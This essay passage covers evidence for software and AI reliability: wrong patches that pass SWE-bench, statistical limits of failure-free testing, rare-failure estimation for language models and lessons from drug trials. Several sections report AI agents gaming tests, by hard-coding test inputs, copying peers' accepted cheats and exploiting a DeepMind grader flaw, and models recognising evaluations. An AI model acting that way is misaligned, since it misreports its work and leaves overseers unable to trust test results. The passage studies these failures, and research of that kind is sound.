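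In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers ran all of the developers' tests on passing patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches broke something that worked with the human fix. Counting these as failures lowered the tools' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The true error rate is probably higher, because this check can't detect mistakes that the developers' tests don't cover.

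Even so, 7.8% is far below GenProg's 95%. The studies used different programs and standards of correctness, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. People also write incorrect fixes. Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 operating system fixes, which found that 14% to 24% were incorrect.

The tests themselves can be faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used language models to audit the 731 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, and the models flagged 200. Some tests missed part of the change they were meant to check, so a wrong patch could pass. Others required behaviour or names that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct patch could fail. The new version repairs some tasks and drops others, leaving 642.

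### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent can also read the tests and write code aimed at passing them, like the patch that handles only the year 1900. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent that passed every test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

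When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their code, which marked work as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Much of the effect came from learning what the system would accept. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

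Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels to show what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one of the two problems Vaid gave the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

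A cheat has also spread without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had passed the other 34, which made nearly half of the final score meaningless. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the agents had been instructed not to cheat, that only 14% did, and that about a quarter raised the alarm.

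If agents copy one another, their results are not independent. Sixteen programs that pass may all contain the same trick, so together they are much weaker evidence than sixteen independent successes would be.

### How much better checking helps

The simplest remedy is to check programs with tests that the search has never used. Running the developers' remaining tests revealed that 7.8% of the agents' passing patches were wrong, and Qi and colleagues' extra tests eventually eliminated every wrong patch from GenProg. If fresh tests resemble real use, a long run without failures can also support a statistical guarantee. But once the search uses the results of fresh tests, those tests become part of the selection test, as happened with GenProg's 13 new wrong patches.

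Software can generate extra tests with little effort. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes one such tool, DiffTGen, which has exposed wrong patches from GenProg, Kali and other repair systems. Random tests are better at finding common errors than rare ones. In the February example, ten years chosen at random from the 400-year cycle have about a 94% chance of exposing the patch that deletes leap years, but only about a 2.5% chance of exposing the one that mishandles the year 2000.

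Generated tests need correct outputs to compare against. Qi and colleagues point out that when a program is faulty, the easiest way to get those outputs may be to fix the program by hand first. A proof checker could cover every input instead of a sample, but somebody would still have to write the specification.

Human review worked well when reviewers were looking for errors. Qi and colleagues identified 105 of GenProg's 110 passing patches as wrong and wrote a test that exposed each error. In an earlier study, other researchers had asked developers how easy a selection of GenProg's patches would be to maintain. The patches did well, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that any developers had noticed the errors.

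AI reviewers can also catch cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running on the same model as the agents approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat. Honest agents' warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

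## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

Hidden tests are better evidence than tests that a search has already used, but it takes a great many of them to show that failures are rare. *Black-box* testing means supplying inputs and checking outputs without looking inside the system. The same short calculation gives the most that a run of such tests without a failure can show, whether the system is an evolved circuit, a hand-written program or a neural network.

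### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails with a fixed probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be remarkable luck. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

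(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials give a limit of about 3%.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 4.6 million for 99% confidence. That is only about 50% more trials, whereas each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many. If one of the 3 million trials failed, the tester could show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in a million.

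A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. Even failures this rare matter for language models because people send them billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To be 95% confident that a system averages less than one failure per billion uses, a developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure.

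The number of trials is the only fact about the tests or the system that the formula uses. The same number of trials without a failure therefore gives the same limit whether engineers bred the program or derived it from a sound theory. The derivation may be a good reason to expect fewer failures, but it is separate evidence.

### A hundred thousand years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what this kind of testing would involve for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Their example system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before it failed.

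The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, about 114,000 years with 10 copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than 10. Even these figures are optimistic, because one failure gives only a rough idea of the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take a failure-free run about three times as long.

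Having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote does not avoid the wait. If each version failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) explains that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard for everyone. He accepts that voting improves reliability, but measuring how much requires counting the shared failures, which means the same long wait.

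Software may still be this reliable. Littlewood notes that the service records of some civil aircraft have since borne out the safety claims engineers made before the planes flew, but he argues that nobody could have established those claims beforehand by testing. He also mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, where equally competent engineers were wrong.

### Why a falling bug count does not help

Programmers usually fix the bugs they find, so a program's failure rate tends to fall during testing. Butler and Finelli tried fitting a line to this improvement and extending it, using data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

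To meet the one-in-a-billion target, a control program that reads ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> of them. If the line stayed straight, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes. But testers would have to find the 23rd bug before they could fix it, and by the same line it would appear only about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, or once every 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

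Littlewood explains that progress slows sharply because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them does less good. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. An analysis of large IBM systems estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

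Fixes can also introduce new bugs of any severity. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the last fix. The 3/*n* limit then applies again, with a smaller *n*.

### Cheap copies and systems that rarely act

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that respond only occasionally and can be tested much faster than real time. An emergency shutdown program might act once a month, so it needs far fewer successes to get through a ten-hour mission than a flight controller does. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure for the same one-in-a-billion target is:

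| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They warn that slower systems often do more work per input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Checking did take most of the time in a later trial at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports running a control algorithm through 320 tests a second on one processor core. Without the checks, the algorithm could run about a million times a second. Even at the slower speed, one core could finish in four hours the 4.6 million tests needed for a one-in-a-million claim.

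Some programs have so few possible inputs that engineers can test them all and don't need statistics. Ashmore calculates that a modest 32-core computer could take less than a day to test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which is about 134 million combinations. A monitoring program may accept too many inputs to test them all, but if only a few million should trigger a shutdown, engineers can test all of those.

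Copying software costs almost nothing, which weakens Butler and Finelli's assumption of ten copies. A million copies would cut their 1.14 million years of testing for one copy to just over one year. But each copy needs its own realistic inputs, because a million copies flying the same simulated flight amount to one trial. For a system that acts continuously in the physical world, those inputs have to come from a simulator, and the results are only as good as the simulator's model of that world. Ashmore thinks that testing continuous software for millions of hours stretches plausibility.

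### What evidence from outside the tests can add

People usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible failure rates, and shifts weight towards the low rates as the system runs without failing. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini used this method to examine what can be predicted from a record without failures. Littlewood summarises their result as showing that someone who has watched a system run for some number of hours without failure can claim only an even chance that it will run for the same number again.

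That result assumes almost no prior knowledge. In the simplest version of the calculation, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*), which is one-half when *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>. Good prior evidence can act like extra failure-free hours added to *t*<sub>0</sub>. But if someone tests a system for a year, about 8,800 hours, and wants an even chance of another billion hours without failure, the prior evidence would have to be worth nearly a billion hours. The year of testing would hardly matter.

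It's hard to see where such strong evidence could come from. Aviation guidelines recommended careful development practices without setting a numerical target for software errors, and Littlewood found no evidence that good practice guarantees the reliability aircraft need. Even a long record for one development method would show only the average reliability of the programs it produced, and individual programs can differ from that average.

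At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, testing and other evidence together supported a weaker safety claim than originally required. The software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency was originally allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Assessors had records of how engineers produced it, the results of extensive tests and a computer analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of only 1 in 1,000, which engineers found sufficient when they re-examined the safety of the whole plant. Engineers later ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the scale needed to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

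Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup, and Littlewood uses it to show how reasoning about a design could support a stronger claim than tests can. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and experts who have studied the backup think there is a 1-in-100 chance that it contains any flaw. If a flaw in the backup is no more likely when the main system fails, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This assumption is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently, because whether the backup contains a flaw does not depend on the difficulty of each input. However, the one-in-a-million claim is only as reliable as the experts' 1-in-100 estimate, and testing the two systems together could not practically confirm the claim.

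### How the bound fails

Suppose a program has passed 3 million trials, so the formula gives an upper limit of one in a million for its failure rate. That limit can be badly wrong if the tests or the program did not meet certain conditions.

The trials have to resemble real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe programs that stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The developer's records would usually leave that mode out. If a new customer's equipment sends the combination once in every 1,000 uses, the program will fail a thousand times as often as the limit allows, even though every record is accurate. Conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs can matter too. In another of their examples, a developer had taken care to avoid any reliance on satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when assessors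 switched on a jammer.

Software that runs for long periods may respond differently depending on what has happened since it started. In that case, Ladkin and Littlewood would count everything between start-up and shutdown as one trial. A client who reports 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system may therefore have far fewer than 100 million trials.

The tester also has to recognise every failure. If the checking method catches only one failure in ten, an apparent limit of one failure in a million trials is really one in 100,000. If the method never catches some kind of failure, even a billion trials put no limit on how often that kind occurs. Most of libtiff's test scripts, for example, ignored damaged images. With language models, testers must first decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026)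 found that the gaps between models' failure rates changed with the definition of failure.

Test results apply only to the program that was tested. Changing one line after the 3 million trials produces a new program that has had no trials, and a commercial AI service can change in less obvious ways. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how often the company's models misbehaved in real conversations. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Both the conversations and OpenAI's instructions to the models had changed along the way.

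If a system behaves differently when tested, the tests don't show how it will behave in use. Ofria's self-copying programs stopped copying when they received the test inputs, so they could have passed any number of such tests. Some language models can also recognise evaluations. The test equipment itself can cause the difference, as with Layzell's evolved NOT gate, which worked only while he had an oscilloscope connected to it.

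Finally, the formula does not apply to a system that was chosen because it passed those same tests. If a search generates 10,000 candidates that each fail on 2% of inputs, and tests each one on 300 inputs, about 23 will pass every test, since each has about a 1-in-430 chance of doing so. The formula would put the failure rate of these 23 below 1%, but their true rate is still 2%, so each would fail about six times on 300 new inputs.

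### Estimating failures too rare to count

Since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate how often language models do things that are too rare to count directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy. Most of the groups use the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce many safe answers and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always chose its likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

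Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set than the one they tested. They measured each test query's chance of producing the unwanted output, even if the query never did so. They took the ten riskiest queries, fitted a straight line relating a rescaled version of that chance to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line to the larger set.

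When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. They drew the large and small sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of question.

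Other methods make the failure more common and then adjust the estimate to correct for this. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected harmful answers and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of an answer. The resulting estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

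Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model fine-tuned to write more secure code. In one case, 2,000 samples typically contained no failures, which doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. They reversed and exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning until failures became common, measured how quickly the rate was changing, and extended that slope back to the real model. With about 1,000 graded samples, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, which might otherwise require hundreds of thousands of samples.

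Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, though one of the others was about eight times too low. Weighting samples from an altered model did worse when that model rarely produced the same failures as the real one, and one such estimate was nearly 80 times too low. All the estimates were for short pieces of code from one small model. Both methods also need the model's internal probabilities, so they require more than black-box access.

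*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies rare behaviour using only prompts and replies. The researchers sampled prompts, kept those with the worst results, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability. However, a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

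Williams and colleagues instead took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Overall, the method did no better for that model than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it usually did better where a rate had changed by half or more. It also cannot reliably detect very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

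Researchers can check any of these estimates only at rates high enough to count directly. Butler and Finelli likewise argued that experiments at moderate failure rates can show that a statistical model of software failure is wrong, but not that it stays right at very low rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that in the rarest cases estimates can be consistently too high or too low, or drop to zero, which a developer could easily mistake for safety.

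## How does medicine come to rely on drugs whose workings are unknown?

A drug company tests a new medicine on a few thousand people at most before doctors start giving it to millions, and often nobody knows exactly how it works. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. According to *A Decade in a Systematic Review*, a survey of research on one drug-screening method, about 7–18% of the drugs on the US market have no defined molecular target.

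### Screening for an effect or aiming at a target

In *phenotypic* screening, researchers test compounds on cells or animals and keep those that have a useful effect, such as killing bacteria or stopping tumour cells from dividing. They don't need to know why a compound works. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* points out that finding the molecule a compound acts on takes further work, and that the effect may not depend on a single molecule.

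*Target-based* discovery starts from a theory of the disease. Researchers pick a molecule, usually a protein, that they think drives the illness, and look for a compound that blocks or activates it. The leukaemia drug imatinib came from this approach. In 1960 researchers found an abnormal chromosome in the white blood cells of patients with one form of leukaemia. By 1985 they had linked it to a fused protein that seemed to make the cells cancerous, and chemists then developed imatinib to block that protein.

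Theory often plays a smaller part in target-based discovery than the name suggests. Researchers mostly use it to choose the target against which they test compounds, and they find the compounds by searching. Three researchers at the drug company Novartis traced 45 target-based drugs to their starting points. Twenty-one began with screening, mostly robotic tests of large compound libraries against the chosen target. Another 18 began with relatives of compounds already known to act on that target or a similar one. Chemists had rationally designed the starting compound for only six.

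Researchers sometimes start with a theory of how a drug will work and abandon it during development. The cholesterol drug ezetimibe came from a target-based project, but the researchers noticed that their lead compound had an effect in living animals that its action on the target didn't explain, so they pursued that effect instead. Understanding can also come after the drug is found. Researchers found sirolimus by screening, and studying how it worked then helped them discover a major system that controls cell growth.

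### Three counts of where drugs came from

Researchers have counted how many drugs each route has produced, and their answers seem flatly contradictory. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How Were New Medicines Discovered?*, looked at *first-in-class* drugs, which act in a way that no earlier approved drug did. The Novartis team extended the count by five years. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years to find the origins of all approved drugs.

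| Count | Drugs compared | Target-based | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | First-in-class small molecules, 1999–2008 | 17 | 28 phenotypic, 5 other |
| Novartis team | All first-in-class drugs, 1999–2013 | 78 | 33 without a target, 2 other |
| Sadri | All approved small molecules | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify *biologics*, large molecules such as antibodies that manufacturers grow in living cells. Swinney and Anthony put the 25 first-in-class biologics in a separate category. The Novartis team counted biologics as target-based, because researchers usually make an antibody to attack a particular protein. If we do the same with Swinney and Anthony's figures, target-based discovery leads by 42 drugs to 28 instead of trailing.

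The Novartis team also reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for testing large numbers of mostly random compounds, which produced only eight of their 113 drugs. Another 25 began with a substance whose effects were already known, sometimes from traditional medicine. Swinney and Anthony had counted drugs like these as phenotypic. Sadri's count covers a long period, so it includes many drugs from before molecular biology, when nobody could have aimed at a target. That count comes to about one drug in ten, although the reported figures differ. Sadri's own summary gives 9.4%, while Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge‐Guided Graph Learning Approach Bridging Phenotype‐ and Target‐Based Drug Discovery*, report it as 123 drugs out of 1,144, or 10.8%.

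None of these counts includes the failures, so we can't tell from them which route is more likely to succeed. Twenty-eight drugs from a hundred projects, for example, would be a far better record than 45 from a thousand. Swinney and Anthony suspected that target-based work was producing too little for the money spent, since companies had put most of their effort into it. The Novartis team replied that drugs take a long time to develop. The median time from the first key publication to approval was 22 years, and work on all but four of the 33 drugs found without a target began before 1985, when researchers were just starting to get the tools for target-based work.

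Swinney and Anthony's figures for later drugs in an existing class are more one-sided, with 83 from target-based work and 30 from phenotypic screening. That makes sense if theory is most useful once someone has shown that acting on a particular target helps patients.

Regulators judge a drug in much the same way regardless of where it came from or whether anyone can explain how it works. Swinney and Anthony list the mechanism as unknown for nine of their 28 phenotypic drugs, including the heart drug ranolazine, and all nine had been approved.

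### How a trial does without an explanation

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 typically gives it to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug helps. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter this process are never approved, and about half of those that reach Phase 3 fail there. Companies abandon some for commercial reasons, but all of them had done well enough in the laboratory for a company to fund expensive human trials.

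In a randomised trial, patients are chosen at random to get the drug. Doctors can't steer healthier patients towards it, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in outcomes luck could plausibly produce. Suppose 1,500 patients take a drug and 1,500 take a placebo, and 105 die in the drug group compared with 150 in the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, a gap that large would turn up in about three trials in a thousand. The calculation doesn't depend on how the drug works or on what anybody believes about the disease.

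In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. People often feel better because they expect to, and doctors who expect an improvement tend to see one.

When many drugs are tested, some useless ones will pass by luck. By the usual standard of evidence, a drug with no effect has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in a trial, so if a thousand such drugs are tested once each, about 25 will seem to work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required two successful trials, which on average fewer than one of the thousand would pass.

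A trial's result is a statistical guarantee, so it covers people like those who took part. Doctors constantly apply it to patients who are older or have other illnesses, and they have to judge for themselves how much difference that makes.

### Harms that trials are too small to see

Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. A Phase 3 trial in which 1,500 people take it has only about a 14% chance of producing even one case. If no cases occurred, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 500.

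A small increase in a common illness can be even harder to spot. If 1% of patients would have had a heart attack anyway and the drug raises that to 1.5%, there will be about 15 heart attacks in the trial group not taking the drug and 22 or 23 in the group taking it. Chance alone produces a gap of that size in about a fifth of trials. But if a million people then take the drug, it will cause 5,000 heart attacks.

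Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and researchers compare the medical records of people who took the drug with those of people who did not. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) turned out to have a safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act. The FDA issued 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and 59 other safety announcements. Companies withdrew three drugs.

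The first such action typically took 4.2 years, by which time many people may have taken the drug. But only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that trials usually answer the main question correctly but miss some of the risks. Problems were more common among drugs given accelerated approval, which companies can get based on a promising early measure rather than proof that patients do better.

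### Sound theories that killed or injured people

Relying on an early measure can go badly wrong. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to continue on it or switch to a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the outcome for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

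Each step of the reasoning had evidence behind it, except the step from fewer extra heartbeats to fewer deaths. Doctors judged the drugs by how well they reduced the extra beats, but the drugs did so in a way that killed people. Discovering this required comparing deaths with those in a group that didn't get the drug, because more measurements of heartbeats would not have revealed it.

In 2006 a much smaller trial in London failed within hours. It tested TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells through a surface protein called CD28. In animals the antibody had boosted the cells that calm the immune system, and its makers hoped to treat arthritis and leukaemia with it. Six healthy men received a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) describes how all six had a violent immune reaction and ended up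 in intensive care with failing organs, though all survived.

The monkeys had seemed a good model because their CD28 closely matches the human version. Eastwood and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412 Trial Failure Explained by Species Differences*, found that one type of immune cell carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. The designers understood how their antibody attached to CD28 but were wrong about where else in the human body CD28 was. Staff had also dosed the men only minutes apart, leaving little chance to stop after the first reaction. European regulators later advised companies to start from the lowest dose likely to have any effect and to leave a gap between dosing the first volunteers.

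A drug can also act on molecules that its designers never considered. *Whole proteome mapping of compound-protein interactions* gives the example of BIA 10-2474, which caused severe side effects in a clinical trial, and attributes this kind of harm to drugs binding to unintended proteins. A correct account of what a drug does to its target can't rule out such harm, because it doesn't cover the body's other proteins.

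### Genetics and the choice of target

Theory is more useful for choosing what to test. *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (Minikel et al., 2024) compared drug programmes whose targets had support from human genetics with programmes without it. A target has genetic support if people born with a variant of the relevant gene have an unusually high or low risk of the disease. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market.

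If 8% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 21% of supported ones do, so most supported programmes would still fail. But the gain is worth having because clinical trials account for almost all the cost of developing a drug, as Ruxandra Teslo and Jack Scannell point out in a passage that *measuring drug target success* cites.

Genetic evidence may be so useful partly because it resembles a randomized trial. Children inherit gene variants from their parents at random, and each variant then acts in a human body for a lifetime. Theories based on mice or cells in a dish lack this kind of evidence. The comparison is still indirect, since a drug started at age 60 may not have the same effect as a variant present from birth.

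### Drugs found with AI

Insilico Medicine credits AI with the discovery of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI both to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. Rentosertib is among the furthest along in development of the drugs credited to AI. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more by the end, and the 17 on placebo 20 ml less.

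That result is encouraging, but two groups of fewer than 20 people could differ greatly by chance, and the trial mainly tested safety. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announces that a Phase 3 trial began in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

AI has sped up the search for drugs much more than it has sped up proving that they work. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, expects companies to push for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional efficacy trial. Cutting a trial to a tenth of its size roughly triples the smallest effect it can reliably detect. To make up for the weaker evidence, the company would have to rely on the AI's prediction. That might be reasonable one day if such predictions had a good record of matching the results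 of full-sized trials, but building that record requires running those trials.

### London's argument for accepting black boxes

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's history to argue that medical AI shouldn't have to be explainable. Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs*. London describes much medical decision-making as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", meaning that doctors know a treatment is associated with recovery but have no theory that predicts this and don't know the steps in between. Much the same is true of a neural network that has learned to spot cancer in scans. Medicine accepts the treatment after good trials, so London thinks it should accept the network after good trials too.

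London thinks the demand for explanations comes from fields such as structural engineering, where the theory is nearly complete. Medical theories are less complete and have often misled people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing a program people can understand over an opaque one that catches more disease harms patients.

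A program for predicting deaths from pneumonia is the usual counterexample. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The hospital records did show this pattern, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

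London replies that the network predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was who dies under current treatment. The mistake would be to use it for another purpose without testing it for that purpose. He is right, and a randomised trial of sending patients home based on the network's predictions would have exposed the problem. But asthma patients would have died in the trial, whereas looking inside a model exposed the problem without harming anyone. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have found nothing wrong.

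Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a correct prediction helps patients only if doctors act on it sensibly, and that doctors tend to ignore or misuse advice they don't understand. A slightly less accurate program that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good than a more accurate one. A trial can test this if it measures patients' health as well as the program's accuracy.

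Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a problem that better trials wouldn't solve. Suppose a validated program recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor is supposed to help her weigh this against the alternatives according to what matters to her, but can't do that without knowing why the program ranked it first. Holm accepts that a program's good record may be enough for some other decisions.

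Current software may not be able to give the explanation Holm wants. Most explanations of neural networks are approximations that a second program produces afterwards, such as a map of which parts of an image mattered most. Critics say these create a false sense of understanding. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that they are valuable even if they don't reproduce the network's actual reasoning.

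### How far an AI system is like a drug

A lithium tablet acts the same way in a trial as at home. Patients and doctors, however, respond to being in a trial, so researchers hide from them who is getting the drug. Some language models can recognise an evaluation, so a fair trial of such a model would also have to hide the test from the model, which no drug regulator has ever had to do with a drug.

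Drugs also come in fixed doses that the body clears, and the harm mostly stays with the person who took them. TGN1412, for example, injured only the six people who received it. Antibiotics are a partial exception, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria that spread to people who never took them. AI agents that share their work are more like antibiotics, as Vaid found when one agent's cheating spread to others. An agent with access to other computer systems may have no obvious equivalent of a maximum dose.

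We can generalise from a trial of 3,000 people to millions because human bodies are broadly alike. The requests that people send to a general-purpose AI system vary much more, and some users choose theirs to make the system misbehave. Even narrow medical programs can fail to generalise. Ratti and Zuchowski describe image classifiers that rely on an irrelevant mark in their training images, and imagine a program that learned to recognise COVID-19 from early symptoms and grew less accurate as the virus changed. Doctors face a similar problem when bacteria and tumours evolve, but that evolution is not a deliberate attempt to make a drug fail, as some users' requests to an AI system are.

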